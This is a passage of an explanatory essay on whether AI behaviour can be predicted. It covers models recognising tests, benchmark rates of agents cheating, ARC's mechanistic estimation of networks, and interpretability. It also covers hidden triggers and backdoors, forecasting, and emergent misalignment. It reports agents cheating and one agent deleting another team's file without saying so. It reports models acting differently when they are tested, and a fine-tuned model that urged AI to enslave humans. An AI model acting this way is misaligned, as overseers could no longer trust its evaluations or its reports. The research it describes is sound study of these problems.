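So Arvan's argument is weak when the condition is arbitrary, but stronger when the condition is that nobody is checking, because a model might be able to detect a test in a way that an emerald can't detect a jeweller and change colour. He is also right that no safe test can give a model real power over, say, a national electricity grid, so evidence about how it would behave with that power has to come from simulations or from giving it less power.

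### Models that recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use; 413 were tests and 333 were real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) had reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

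Some of this recognition depends on style. Li and colleagues had models judge real conversations by other models, and every judge was less likely to mistake Claude's conversations for tests than those of other models. A tester who takes real conversations from one company's models and tests from another's may therefore measure the ability to tell the companies' models apart.

Williams and colleagues found even clearer recognition when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones, which look real because everything up to the last reply comes from a real conversation.

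A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or behave differently if it does. But models' written reasoning sometimes mentions that they are being tested. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the share of cases in which one model showed signs of recognising a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during a single training run. Researchers at OpenAI report that recognising tests has already affected the results of alignment tests.

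A model may behave better in a test because someone is watching, or worse because it treats a simulated action as harmless, so a tester can't correct for the effect by adding a fixed allowance to the measured rate. Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem for ordinary use, but nobody has a stock of real conversations in which a model controlled an electricity grid. Testers have to invent artificial tests for situations like that, where a change in behaviour would do the most damage.

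### What a measured rate can tell a user

Gray Swan's tracker, which launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Scores ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

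A gap that large is good evidence about which of the two models to choose for similar work. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0 per cent, may be partly due to chance.

The average can also hide frequent cheating in one kind of situation. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent, but a company whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating in one task out of five. Repeating the same scenarios makes the score more precise, but doesn't add new kinds of situation. Even if a model never cheated in any of the 25, it might still cheat in up to 11 per cent of the kinds of situation they represent, by the exact version of the rule of three. This figure assumes the scenarios are a random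 sample, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote them.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent when the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would count as failure, but these instructions made four models cheat more. Cheating can also be miscounted. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

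A company that plans to give GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 tasks a day therefore shouldn't expect exactly 80 cases of cheating. It would do better to run the agent on a random sample of 300 of the company's own tasks, using the company's own instructions, and have someone check the results carefully. If none involves cheating, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent, as long as the tasks, the instructions and the agent's surroundings stay much the same.

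## Can the internals be modelled?

Landry's second requirement is a model of what happens inside the system. Anyone who has the system's file can read every weight and record every activation, which brain scientists can't do with a brain, so lack of access isn't what makes this requirement hard to meet. A copy of the system is a perfectly accurate model, but it handles only one input at a time.

A more useful model would be shorter than the system, or would help us answer questions that we can't answer by running the system. Above all, it would predict what the system does with inputs nobody has tried, just as an engineer's equations predict how a bridge will respond to loads it has never carried. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for such models of neural networks by working out what computations the weights perform.

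### Networks small enough to explain

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on the theory of AI alignment, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for this kind of work. ARC has spent most of its time on the networks that take in a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the list 4, 9, 7, the right answer is "third".

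These networks process one number at a time. At each step, every neuron applies the ReLU rule to a weighted sum of the new number and all the neurons' previous values. After the last number, the network computes a score for each position and outputs the highest-scoring position.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and ten weights. Its lists contain only two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. ARC worked out by hand a set of weights that does this perfectly. The first neuron finishes with the second number minus the first, and the second neuron finishes with the first number minus the second, with any negative result replaced by zero. For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step and 2 and 0 after the second. A positive value in the first neuron raises the score of the first position, so the network chooses the 3.

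The weights that training found are close to these but not identical, and ARC used them to calculate how often the network is wrong. The difference between its two scores is always

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which neurons are on. There are six cases. In four of them the network always gives the right answer. In the other two, which include all pairs of nearly equal numbers, a₀ and a₁ should be the same but differ by about one part in 2,048.

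We can picture each pair of numbers as a point on a map, with x₀ running east and x₁ running north. The right answer changes at the diagonal line where x₀ = x₁, but the network's answer changes at a line whose two halves are each off by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The two slivers between the lines therefore take up about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle, or about 1 part in 13,000. ARC draws the numbers from a bell curve that makes every direction equally likely, so the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 lists. The measured error rate is very close to this. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs, whereas this calculation took a few arithmetic operations and no runs.

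The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. It has too many cases for a good explanation to go through them one by one, but some of its parts are approximate mirror images of others. ARC used these symmetries to estimate the network's accuracy about as efficiently as sampling would, and thinks it more or less understands the network. ARC also used what it learned to build a version that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

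ARC has not fully explained a network with 16 neurons and 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and finds the second-largest correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. It has worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Others help to calculate what the largest number would be if one position were left out, which gives the second-largest when that position holds the maximum. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that works this way, and it is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC can't match most of the 16 to neurons in the handmade version. So ARC has a good idea of how a network *could* solve the problem, but it can't deduce from the weights that this one is right 95 per cent of the time and not 80.

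ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computing. To rule out lucky guesses, a method has to work on average across many slightly altered copies of the network. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have met the challenge. One reader found a simple formula that closely fits the activity of four neurons, but found it by watching the network run, and ARC wants a deduction from the weights.

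More work on modelling the two smaller networks produced better estimates and then better networks, so Landry's claim to Rutt that more work on modelling an AI system brings people no closer to anything is wrong in those cases. But a network with 432 weights is still too hard to model, and a large language model has hundreds of millions of times as many weights.

### When is an explanation complete?

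People can easily feel that they understand a network without being able to predict anything about it. ARC therefore treats an explanation of a network's performance as a *mechanistic estimate*, which is an estimate of a quantity, such as accuracy, deduced from the network's structure. ARC judges the quality of these estimates in two ways.

One way to judge whether an explanation is complete is to count the coincidences it relies on or leaves unexplained. ARC measures these in bits, where one bit is as surprising as correctly calling a coin toss. For the ten-weight network, ARC checked the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them, which came to 14 bits. Checking which coefficient was larger in each of four cases added 4 bits, and checking that the coefficients nearly matched in the other two cases added about 22, bringing the total to 40. ARC regards an explanation as complete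 if this total is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. Training plausibly had to make both pairs of coefficients match, and a match to one part in 2,048 is worth 11 bits, so 40 seems about right.

This test excludes explanations that only list what a network does. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a full list for a deep network would contain far more bits than the weights do, and it would not help explain why the network works.

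ARC more often uses its other test, which compares an estimate with the one random sampling would give for the same amount of compute. This test is easier to apply and closer to what an auditor needs.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC gives an example of how knowledge of a system's structure could reveal failure rates far too low for sampling to measure. Suppose that a program examines a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions are all true. Each is true for one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

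10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

It would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe by sampling. ARC says about three million runs would be enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. That is a little optimistic, since a million runs have a 37 per cent chance of missing a one-in-a-million event, but even a hundred times as many runs would be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If the second and third were always true whenever the first was, the real rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Butler and Finelli had the same difficulty with voting among separately written programs. ARC wants to use the weights, not tests, to establish independence.

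The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that something like this is always possible. An auditor who runs a network on 1/ε² random inputs can expect a squared error of about ε² times the variance of the outputs. The principle holds that for every kind of network there is an estimating algorithm, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation, such that the algorithm

- takes no longer than some fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs;
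- has an average squared error of at most ε² × Var, where Var is the variance of the outputs;
- is mechanistic.

For example, with ε = 0.01, the algorithm may use about as much compute as 10,000 runs. If the behaviour occurs half the time, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error should be at most half a percentage point.

An explanation could meet these conditions by just containing the answer. ARC prevents this by requiring the same explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for it to contain all the answers.

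ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is that an estimator must never assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, an estimator that relies on sampling would conclude that it nearly always does, whereas a mechanistic estimator would record those hundred results and leave its estimate for the other inputs unchanged unless it had a structural reason to revise it. This rule is meant for systems that might behave well only when they are being observed.

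ARC argues that such a cautious method could keep up with sampling because a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause somewhere in the network, and an explanation can identify it. Suppose a circuit takes in 100 bits and outputs 1 for 49 per cent of inputs, where a crude calculation would suggest 50. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But if the explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

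The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and people may be unable to read it. ARC expects trained networks to contain structure far too complicated for anyone to understand in full, so it wants explanations in a formal language that only the estimating algorithm has to process. People could then have a working model of a system's internals without understanding the system any better than they do now. Landry's requirement doesn't exclude this, since an engineer can use a program to calculate the stresses in a bridge without following every step.

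However, people would still have to trust the estimator on behaviours too rare to sample, which are the main reason for wanting it. They could check its estimates against samples only for common behaviours. The principle also covers only average accuracy, so it would support predictions of rates but not guarantees.

### What a hidden trigger would look like

For example, a model might behave well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, pointed out that a tester who only watches outputs has to write an input that convinces the model of the date. She might forge newspaper articles, but a capable model may notice an inconsistency, such as the wrong president.

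A developer with a good estimator can describe a wide range of articles, with the president's name and other details chosen at random, instead of producing one convincing forgery. It doesn't matter if most of these articles are unconvincing. Perhaps one neuron responds to the name and two others respond to other clues, and the model behaves badly when all three are active. An algorithm that examines the weights could detect this combination even if it never appeared in a sample. The developer could then train the model to reduce the estimated probability of bad behaviour. This would answer Arvan's worry about "tell the truth until", at least for triggers that leave a recognisable structure in the weights.

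So far the evidence from language models is discouraging. Hilton described experiments on models with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. The task was to estimate how often a model would give the highest score to a randomly chosen token, such as "tree", when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model, and the researchers ran the models a billion times to find the true rates. The best method based on internals did better than plain sampling, but two methods that steered the sampling towards promising inputs, without explaining anything about the model, did better still.

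### Random networks and trained ones

ARC then turned to a simpler problem, networks whose weights are still random because training hasn't started. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports ARC's main result on this problem. The aim is to estimate the average output of a random MLP (multilayer perceptron, a plain layered network of neurons without attention) when its inputs follow a bell curve.

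The method starts with the statistics of the inputs and calculates the statistics of each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network. For instance, if the sum that a neuron receives follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, its average output after the ReLU rule is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The method also tracks how neurons vary together, but doing this exactly would soon become unmanageable, so it simplifies the description after every layer. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this alternation of exact steps and simplifications as a general recipe, which ARC has applied to several other random problems.

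For a network with n neurons per layer, the method needs about 1/n as much time as sampling for the same accuracy, if the layers are wide enough and not too numerous. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also gave some good estimates for events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect. In practice it often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC hasn't optimised the program for real hardware.

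Deep networks are a serious problem for these methods, because each simplification introduces errors that later layers can magnify. In May 2026 ARC launched a contest with a $100,000 prize pool to find better methods. Entrants could use sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best method to avoid it.

The first phase used networks with 32 layers, and sampling did better. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that many of the strongest ran the networks on very evenly spread inputs. The survey's most notable mechanistic entry had 77 per cent less error than a version of ARC's method, but about eight times as much as one of these evenly spread samples. One of the best-scoring entries used knowledge of the networks' structure to supplement sampling. It corrected a sample's result with a calculation of what should happen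 in the first nine layers, which reduced the error by 17.6 per cent.

AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest, announced in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the final phase would use wider and shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each. These should suit ARC's method better. Entries were due by 17 October 2026.

Modelling trained networks is much harder. AIcrowd calls it "remarkably hard" and the contest's ultimate goal. Suppose three neurons are each on half the time and every pair looks unrelated, but the third is on only when exactly one of the other two is on, and always then. A summary that records only averages and pairs will miss the three-way relationship. Such relationships are usually too weak to matter in a random network, but training can create strong ones and make the output depend on them. ARC hopes to give the estimator advice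 about which relationships to track, and to update that advice after every training step.

In the 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director considers giving GPT-5.6 randomly generated mathematics problems. Anyone can run the model and find that it solves most of them, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works. Landry's 2023 claim that no usable model of an AI system's internals exists is therefore still true of large language models, if a usable model has to predict how well they will perform.

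The essay divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that everything a network does has some explanation, as physicists and mathematicians generally assume about the patterns they study. The executive director thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. The essay puts the chance of this below 50 per cent, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete at about 10 per cent.

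### Why explanations may be hard to find

Interpretability researchers often look for a *circuit*, which is a part of a network that produces some behaviour by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that finding the smallest circuit is intractable in the worst case, even for plain layered networks, assuming NP-complete problems are intractable. Many approximate versions are intractable too. Trying every combination of neurons is feasible for a network of 16, which has 65,536 combinations, but not for a network of 10,000, which has about 10³⁰¹⁰.

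Less ambitious searches are easy. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the behaviour changes, and then put the last one back. The remaining neurons form a circuit, and at least one of them is indispensable. The circuit may also contain thousands of dispensable neurons, which make it harder for a person to read but are much less of a problem for a program that uses it to make predictions. As with verification, trained networks may be easier to search than the worst case.

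A harder problem is that one network can have several good explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical tasks, such as reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. They found that many circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could fit several accounts of what it was computing. The usual tests of an explanation didn't narrow these explanations to one.

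Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Two accounts that agree on every input make the same predictions, so an auditor can use either. The danger is that two accounts may agree on every tested input but disagree on the rest, as Arvan's two rules do. This is a good reason to deduce estimates from the weights, as ARC insists on doing.

Some networks may be impossible to explain from their weights alone. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can build certain kinds of network with hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection will detect. This is a concern for a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. But the proof involves a builder who uses cryptography to hide something on purpose, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks.

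Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch the whole of training and record each piece of structure as it appears, before anything can obscure it. A developer could do this with her own model, but a customer who received only the finished weights could not.

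Researchers still know little about how to recognise structure and describe it to an estimator. One ARC researcher admits that the organisation doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Reading a model's activity

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from seeking complete explanations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on breaking networks down into understandable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*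 describes it as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well.

These decisions don't show that complete explanations are impossible. Lindsey says Anthropic is in a hurry because watching what models write is becoming less informative. People who monitor a model usually read its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

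Translating activations into text has been more successful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One describes in text the activations at some point in the original model, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activations.

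Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, even though it hadn't written this. An auditor who knows which tests a model recognised can give them less weight when predicting how it will behave in real use. In another experiment, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and they did better when they could use the descriptions.

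But the descriptions may be wrong. Training does not explicitly reward them for being true or even understandable, and a false detail could remain if it helped with the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activity into text, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main defence. Researchers are still improving them. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how they improved a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, partly by discarding readings that were mostly noise.

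All these tools examine a model while it processes a particular input. A description of its activations can reveal that the model is about to do something harmful in time for somebody to stop it. This helps with Landry's fifth requirement, constraining the system, more than with predicting its behaviour on inputs it hasn't received.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Some researchers think the pessimism about complete explanations is premature. For years, a main obstacle seemed to be that single neurons do several unrelated jobs. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, and that nobody could therefore understand the neurons without first training another model to separate the concepts.

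Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence, estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are still unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

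Many of the apparent oddities developed in ordinary ways. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. That phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the neuron looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't watched it develop.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis is right, it removes a major obstacle, but understanding each neuron isn't enough to predict what a network will do, because that also depends on how the neurons work together. For example, ARC has formulas for five of the neurons in its 432-weight network, which are more precise than a label such as "responds to the *Titanic*", but it still can't deduce how often the network is right.

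Replying to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field's founders wanted to anticipate problems nobody had yet seen, including in future models. By that standard, a list of the contexts in which each neuron has been active is only a start, because researchers compile it from texts they already have. They would have stronger evidence if they used the neurons' descriptions to predict how often a model would fail on a new kind of task, and then ran the model to check.

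### Systems that keep learning

An explanation of a network applies to its current weights. Ellen's question is about systems whose weights keep changing. She asks whether anyone can model code that a system will learn later, from inputs nobody knows yet. If an assistant learns from every customer, its weights next year will depend partly on what customers say to it before then. Nobody can write down those weights today, however well they understand the current ones.

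Even a system with fixed weights can have internal state that changes over time. An agent that stores notes between tasks, for example, may behave differently in June because of something it read in March. Its weights determine how it responds to its notes, so an auditor can include a range of possible notes in her test inputs. In principle, she can do the same for a system that keeps updating its weights, by treating everything it will have learned from as one very long input, but a year of conversations is much harder to sample than a page of notes.

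Someone predicting a system's behaviour can know its learning rule in advance. A navigation app learns about traffic from its users all day, and nobody can say which road it will recommend next Friday. But if it can learn only how long each road takes, it will still recommend roads. A rule that can change any weight in a general-purpose model offers no such assurance, and unwanted behaviour could develop through a series of changes that each looked harmless.

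ARC's plan to update its explanations at every step of training could in theory continue after a system's release. ARC hopes that keeping the explanation up to date would take no more compute than the learning itself. But the explanation would describe only the system's current weights, not those that future inputs will produce. A company that lets its assistant learn only overnight can analyse and test the new version each morning before customers use it. If the company runs a thousand copies that each learn continuously from different customers, it will have a thousand different systems to explain, and each may have changed by the time the analysis is finished.

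## Can the outputs and their effects be forecast?

Landry's third requirement is to predict the system's outputs. The most direct method is to run a copy, but small numerical differences between runs can change what a model writes and, over a long task, what an agent does.

### Same prompt, different answers

A chatbot's answers vary partly because of its random draws, which people can control. Rutt mentioned on The Jim Rutt Show that some image generators let the user set a *seed*, the number from which the program calculates its random draws, and so get the same picture every time. With a language model, people can also set the *temperature* to zero, which makes the program always take the most probable token, but the same prompt can still get different answers.

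The underlying cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. So the total depends on the order of the additions, and a language model performs billions of them for every token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced the variation in the order of the sums to *batching*, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because AI chips do many sums in parallel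 and some finish sooner than others. The paper showed that this was mostly wrong, since repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave the same result every time.

In one test, the model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

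The engineers then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, another widely used program for running models, adopted the same approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials under normal settings, and only one with the fix.

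Whoever runs the server can therefore predict the output exactly, if they are willing to pay for it and keep the same chips and software. A customer who sends requests to somebody else's server usually can't, but most of the variation may not matter to her. For example, both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, because Queens is part of New York City.

### Where small differences lead

An agent's run may contain millions of tokens, so two runs have many more chances to diverge than two 1,000-token answers. The consequences depend on whether the runs still reach the same outcome. Two agents that search for a train in different words may still buy the same ticket. But if one of them buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, the outcomes will stay different.

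Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson measured how far long runs diverge in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Their agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, for more than 20 million tokens per run. Each model played five times, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Random sampling was on, so rounding was not the only source of variation. One good run would have been a poor basis for predicting the next, and five runs are too few to show how often bad ones happen.

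A common way to forecast an agent's success on a long task is to multiply together its chances of getting each step right. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed about 90 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. Agents often notice and correct their mistakes, which makes the forecast too pessimistic, but one mistake may also make others more likely.

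Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues tested the second possibility in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The models' accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the text. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect. So errors can make later errors more likely in one model and not in another, and a forecaster has to measure this for the model she intends to use.

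### Forecasting from smaller models

Developers would like to know what a model will be able to do before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training it. They can predict one number very well. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token: it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. As the amount of computing C used in training increases, the loss tends to follow a curve

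L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where b is negative and c is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. OpenAI fitted such a curve to small models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

But people want to know what the model can do, and the loss doesn't measure that directly. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, raising the accuracy per token from 50 to 90 per cent raises the success rate from 0.1 to 35 per cent. A tester who looks only at final answers sees almost no success in small models, and then a sudden jump in larger ones. She can forecast better by measuring the accuracy of each token, provided she knows which tokens matter.

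On some tasks, the trend in performance even reverses as models get larger. One task that OpenAI tested requires a model to judge whether a bet was sensible from its odds, not its outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so anyone simply extrapolating the trend would have expected GPT-4 to fail badly, but it got nearly every question right.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found that performance on downstream tasks followed a smooth, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of the cases they examined, and that small changes to an experiment's set-up could reverse a trend. A model's loss is more predictable, probably because it averages over a much wider variety of text than a single task contains.

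### Predicting success question by question

A model's average test score is a poor guide to whether it will answer a particular question correctly. A model that gets 79.8 per cent on a mathematics test might fail the easiest question and solve the hardest. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success on individual questions by rating what each one requires.

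They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. This puzzle may rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and people checked a sample of its ratings.

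The same scales describe what a model can do. If a model's abilities on four of the scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands more of the second ability than the model has. For the actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate simple program for each of 15 models, using the ratings and a measure of how easy it was to guess the answer.

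They scored the forecasts by how often a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does giving every question the model's average accuracy.

| Questions to predict | Program using rated demands | Language model trained to read the questions |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
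| From new benchmarks (published sets of test questions) | 0.75 | 0.69 |

A score of 0.75 is useful but far from exact, since the program puts such a pair in the wrong order one time in four. Its stated probabilities were more impressive, off by only about four percentage points on average even on new benchmarks, compared with twelve for the language model. If it gives each of 1,000 questions a 70 per cent chance of success, about 700 successes is a good forecast, though the probabilities don't identify which 700. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of the co-authors, likewise describes the advantage as marginal in ranking and much clearer in calibration.

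Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a later summary of the work, reports about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks. In the original results, however, 0.88 is GPT-4o's ranking score on *familiar* tasks, not a percentage of correct forecasts. The figures in the table are a safer guide.

The forecasts got worse on new benchmarks mainly for models that reason at length before answering. The forecast score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while the score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models to fail. That shortage will have worsened since, because models have improved a great deal.

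### Can a model predict itself?

Researchers can also ask a model to predict its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues asked models what they would do in imagined situations, such as what the second letter of their answer to a prompt would be. They trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples. If the first model relied only on those examples, the second should have predicted the first's behaviour equally well.

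Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. But models had no advantage in predicting themselves on more complicated tasks, including those with longer answers, where a forecast would save the most work.

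AXRP's *42* (2025), an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on these experiments, discusses whether they test introspection or something else. The distinction matters little for prediction. If the model works out its answer internally and then reports the second letter, it is in effect running a copy of itself, and its forecast takes about as much computation as the answer.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found no sign that models have privileged self-knowledge in a different setting. They asked 21 models which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the probabilities of a very similar model.

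Models can sometimes describe tendencies that nobody has explicitly told them about. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without ever labelling the code as insecure. When asked about its code, the model described it as insecure. A developer could use such answers as a quick warning, but would still need to test the behaviour. A model that misbehaves may also give false answers about itself.

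### A surprise from insecure code

Some of the same researchers had reported a much more surprising result in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They expected the model to write bad code, but it also praised dictators, recommended crimes and declared that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to programming.

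On eight questions chosen to show the effect, about 20 per cent of the answers were of this kind, whereas the original model gave none. On a longer list of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent. They also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with the users saying they wanted it for a computer security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it.

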